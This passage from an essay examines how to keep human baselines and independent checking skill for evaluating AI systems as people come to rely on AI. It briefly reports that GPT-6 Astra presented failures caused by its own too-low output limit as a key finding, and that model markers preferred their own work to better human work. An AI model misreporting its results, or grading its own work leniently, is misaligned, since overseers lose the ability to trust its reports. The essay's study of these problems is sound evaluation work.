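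For now, the cost of human baselines is a bigger problem than a lack of skilled people. METR described timing people as very expensive in its January note, and at that point most of the longer tasks in its suite had only estimated times. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would fail.

### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

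In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19 percent longer on their tasks (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). It began a second experiment that August with 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one, using the tasks where AI was banned as the comparison group.

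By February 2026, METR (2026) had concluded that the new data were unreliable and that it had to change the study. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had banned AI. Another admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

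Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take four hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours alone but two hours with AI. Doing all ten takes 72 hours alone and 36 hours with AI, so AI halves the time. If the developer submits only the first eight, they take 32 hours either way, and AI appears to save no time.

In METR's raw results, developers who had also taken part in the first study saved 18 percent of their time, and new recruits saved 4 percent. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the developers' reluctance.

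These developers had learned to program long before AI tools could do much of it, and METR reported no sign that they had become worse at it. They could work without AI but preferred not to, so researchers can lose a comparison group even when people still have the skill. Studies of never-skilling are even more vulnerable to this problem because they need learners to go without AI for months.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model extra training. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

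A trial that compares people using two different models shows how much better one model is than the other, but not how much either one helps. An earlier trial that included people working without AI could fill the gap. If people with Opus 4.6 were 1.5 times as fast as people without AI in the earlier trial, and people with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6 in the later one, then people with Fable 5 would be about 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast as people without AI. Researchers could repeat this calculation for each new model, but at least one comparison has to include people working without AI, and the result becomes less reliable as the tasks and the people change.

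### Marking AI work by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, uses its staff's skill to find faults in AI models' work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models some of the group's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and people marked the results by the standards Epoch sets for its employees. In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, according to human markers, none of six models met the employee standard on any task.

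One of the October mistakes shows why the marker's own knowledge matters. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. To catch the mistake, a marker has to ask whether the set-up caused the missing answers, and researchers often learn to ask that by ruining some of their own experiments. This is an example of independent skill at work, though another AI system might have caught the mistake too.

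Hong and colleagues don't say whether the markers used AI. The standard expected of an employee may also be changing. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. As its staff use AI for more of their work, the standard will increasingly reflect what an employee can do with AI. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether to hand a task over, but it's no longer an unassisted baseline.

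Some of METR's newer tests also depend on expert judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its researchers considered none of the designs useful. No program can mark such a task, so the result is only as reliable as the researchers' judgement. AI markers aren't yet an obvious replacement, since Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people.

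### Fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI

Most experienced evaluators today learned their field before AI could do much of it. Their successors will come from people who are starting out now, and some occupations now have fewer beginners.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares jobs that are more and less exposed to AI, using US payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the others. The exposed group is therefore about 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent a year earlier. It seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

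AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can say how much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it caused all of it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But it kept growing after interest rates had peaked, it remains when they leave out technology firms, and the declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

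Even if AI caused all of the fall in young people's employment, evaluators would still have enough people to recruit. METR's second developer study had only 57 participants, and the jobs most exposed to AI still employ most of the young people they would otherwise have had. What those people learn once they are hired matters more. The patent trial gave weak evidence that juniors gain less skill from working with AI than seniors do, and a junior who is never hired gains none of the skill that comes from doing the job.

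Brynjolfsson and colleagues also distinguish textbook knowledge from *tacit* knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from mentors. Employment fell among young workers in jobs that depend on textbook knowledge and rose among experienced workers in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge. Knowing when to suspect that an experiment's set-up caused its result is largely tacit. Employers seem to want more people with this knowledge, while hiring fewer who have yet to learn it.

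### Why firms might train too few people

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model of this problem. Novices do routine tasks for experts and accept lower wages because they learn by watching. When they become experts, their skill equals that of the best expert they worked with or the quality of their own best idea, whichever is higher. An expert can save a wage by buying a machine to do the routine tasks, but the next generation then loses a chance to learn. Novices can't afford to pay for their training up front, so the expert has no reason to take that loss into account, and firms automate more entry-level work than is good for society.

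Ide derives a formula for how much this lowers long-run growth in output per person, in percentage points a year:

Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

g is the growth rate before automation (2 percent), and a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over. x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (0.65), and θ describes how widely experts differ in that knowledge (0.5). T is the number of years people spend in each stage, first as novices and then as experts (20).

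If machines take over 30 percent of the tasks, a·x^(1/θ) is 0.3 × 0.65² ≈ 0.127. Raising 1 − 0.127 to the power 0.5/20 gives about 0.9966, so annual growth falls by 102 × 0.0034, or about 0.35 points, from 2 percent to 1.65 percent. If machines take over 5 percent, growth falls by about 0.05 points.

Ide calls these rough calculations rather than a forecast. They leave out any innovation that AI makes possible, which could outweigh the loss, and they assume that every entry-level task teaches something. They also concern economic growth, not the number of people who can find faults in an AI system's work. The model is still useful because it shows how a shortage could develop even if each firm acts sensibly.

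In the model, AI advisers that give people expert-level help partly make up for what experts failed to learn as novices. But novices who expect that help have less reason to learn, so fewer people want apprenticeships. Automation also reduces the number of apprenticeships on offer.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), an essay by a university professor, applies a similar argument to today's productivity gains from AI, which it attributes largely to people who learned their judgement before AI existed. It calls this group "a stock, not a flow". A firm that stops hiring juniors will lack seniors in 15 years, and it will have nobody to poach if its competitors do the same.

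The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for the essay's forecast that the experts of the 2040s will have weaker judgement. The essay accepts that AI could be an excellent tutor but objects that people mostly use it to get answers. Its claim that no commercial model offers productive struggle is too strong, since Gemini's Guided Learning is a commercial tutor, and pupils in Sierra Leone learned more with it. A better question is whether many people would choose such a tool unsupervised, and the Chinese homework data are not encouraging.

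The essay also cites an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with AI did about 19 percentage points worse than those without it on a task the AI couldn't solve. They followed its confident wrong answers. But those consultants had learned their trade before chatbots were common, so training without AI evidently doesn't guarantee that people will check its answers.

### How quickly a pre-AI team would disappear

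Suppose everyone on a team of evaluators trained before AI. Each year, 10 percent of the team leaves, and people who trained with AI replace them. If people leave at random, the share of the team who trained before AI is 0.9ⁿ after n years, which is 59 percent after five years, 35 percent after ten and 12 percent after twenty.

The change could be faster. If the pre-AI staff always leave first because they are older, half remain after five years and none after ten. A team of pre-AI staff that doubles in size by hiring AI-trained people becomes half AI-trained on the day they start.

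All these figures count people by when they trained, not by what they can do. Suppose half of the replacements can do the job well alone because they used AI as a tutor or practised without it. After ten years, about 67 percent of the team could work well alone, counting the 35 percent who remain from the original team and half of the 65 percent who are replacements. Some of the older staff may have lost skill through disuse, though. A team can't tell from CVs how many replacements can work well alone or how many older staff no longer can.

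### When a weaker checker matters

Losing independent skill matters less if the AI system rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and a person checks every answer. Suppose also that an independent checker catches 70 percent of the errors, while one who relies on the same model for a second opinion catches 20 percent.

| Model's error rate (invented numbers) | Errors before checking | Left by the independent checker | Left by the checker who leans on the model |
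|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 (3%) | 80 (8%) |
| 1% | 10 | 3 (0.3%) | 8 (0.8%) |

The better model with the weaker checker leaves 8 errors, while the worse model with the independent checker leaves 30, so in this example improving the model prevents more errors than preserving the checker's skill. With the better model, an independent checker removes only five more errors per thousand answers than the weaker one. That could be well worth having for drug doses but perhaps not for restaurant recommendations.

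Even five may be too many, because a better model's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and the independent checker might no longer catch 70 percent of them. The checker will also reject some correct answers. If it rejected 5 percent of them, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every 7 real errors it caught, and people might soon start ignoring it.

But somebody has to find out that the model's error rate is 1 percent. Suppose an organisation estimates the rate by counting the errors its checkers report. With the worse model, the independent checker reports 70 errors in 1,000 answers and the other checker reports 20, so the model appears to be wrong either 7 percent or 2 percent of the time, depending on the checker. An organisation that believed the lower figure might decide it no longer needed careful checking.

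This is probably the best reason to preserve independent skill, and it also suggests a safeguard that takes little effort. The organisation could plant 50 known errors among the answers. If the second checker found 10 of them, along with 20 of the model's real errors, the organisation could estimate that this person catches about 20 percent of errors and that the true number of real errors is 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100. However, the planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, and someone has to be certain that they are errors.

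### Proofs, better checkers and tasks nobody can do alone

Some checks require hardly any human skill. A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules, and a proof that passes is correct even if nobody understands it. People still have to make sure that it proves the right statement. In the payroll example from the section on programmers, a proof that the software never pays anyone twice wouldn't show that it pays everyone. But reading a one-page statement takes much less unassisted skill than checking hundreds of pages of reasoning. Proof checkers can't be used on a differential diagnosis or a patent claim, because nobody can write down exactly what a good one is.

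Measuring results directly has a similar advantage. In METR's pilot, timing the script can show whether someone has made it faster, however they did it.

People may also check more accurately with AI, as users of the fact-checking system Althea apparently did while they had it. Assisted checkers are normally the better choice for anyone who wants the most accurate verdicts today.

An unassisted person who is worse than the AI can still help if they catch errors the AI misses. Suppose an AI checker catches 90 of 100 errors and a person working alone catches 40. If the person is as likely to notice the errors the AI missed as any others, they should find about 4 of the remaining 10. A person who learned from the same AI what an error looks like might find none of them. So a team should check which errors a person catches that the AI doesn't, as well as comparing their overall scores.

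Other tasks are beyond anyone working alone. ErnestScribbler points out that METR's suite already includes some that no human tester completed, so the human times for those tasks are estimates. Preserving today's skills won't provide a baseline for work that people could never do. Evaluators can compare AI systems with each other, or check the parts of the work that a person can follow, although every part may look fine when the whole is wrong. They may not need every older skill to do this, since keyhole surgeons seem able to judge their own operations without having learned the open versions.

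### How to preserve a baseline

The easiest step is to record what people can do now. If a developer took four hours to do a task in 2025, that measurement stays valid even if developers' skills later change. The record needs the date, the person's experience, and the tools they could use, including whether AI was among them. It should also include failed attempts. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting them raised METR's time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, depending on the method.

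Old scores can help show whether people's skills have changed, although they can't cover new tasks. Every few years, a new group could repeat a sample of the old tasks without AI. If they took six hours on tasks that took the original group four, evaluators could divide the new group's times by 1.5 before comparing them with the old ones. Some of the difference might be due to unfamiliar old software rather than less skill, so the sample should exclude tasks that have become outdated.

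The same method works for judgement. Epoch could keep the models' work from October 2026 along with its staff's marks, and ask its 2030 staff to mark the same work without AI. If they accepted the experiment whose text limit was too low, Epoch would know that its marking had got worse.

Another option is to set up *AI-free cohorts*, groups of people who agree to learn or work without AI for a fixed time. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to get more people to comply. A comparison group of 60 people paid $150 an hour for one eight-hour day would cost $72,000, which many research organisations could afford.

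A cohort that learns without AI for a year or two is much harder to arrange. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a commentary in *Issues in Science and Technology* by researchers at Queen's University in Canada, explains why even capable people might refuse to join. Employers and universities often promote people for how much they produce early on, so someone who takes the time to master the material can fall behind colleagues who produce more with AI. Members of the cohort would need protection, such as a promise not to compare their output with that of AI users.

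Trainees could also give up AI for only some skills. A programme might randomly assign half of its trainees to learn to find bugs without AI and the other half to learn to write specifications without it. Each half would then be the comparison group for the other. Learning one skill without AI might also improve the other, which would make the effect of AI look smaller than it is.

The third measure is to test evaluators regularly without AI. The Queen's University researchers recommend in-person exams, oral defences and structured reviews of people's decisions. In an oral test, poor communication can look like poor understanding, a problem that came up at the computing teachers' workshop. Akbar and colleagues report that some students who had done the work still broke down when a teacher asked what would happen if part of it were changed. A written test in which people mark the faults in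 a piece of work would partly avoid this problem, and planting the errors would make it easy to score.

Annual scores would show whether a team was changing, but finding out whether AI was responsible would take an experiment such as Trattner's. The first annual test is the most urgent. A team that waits until its pre-AI staff have left can measure how good its current staff are, but not whether they are worse than the people they replaced.
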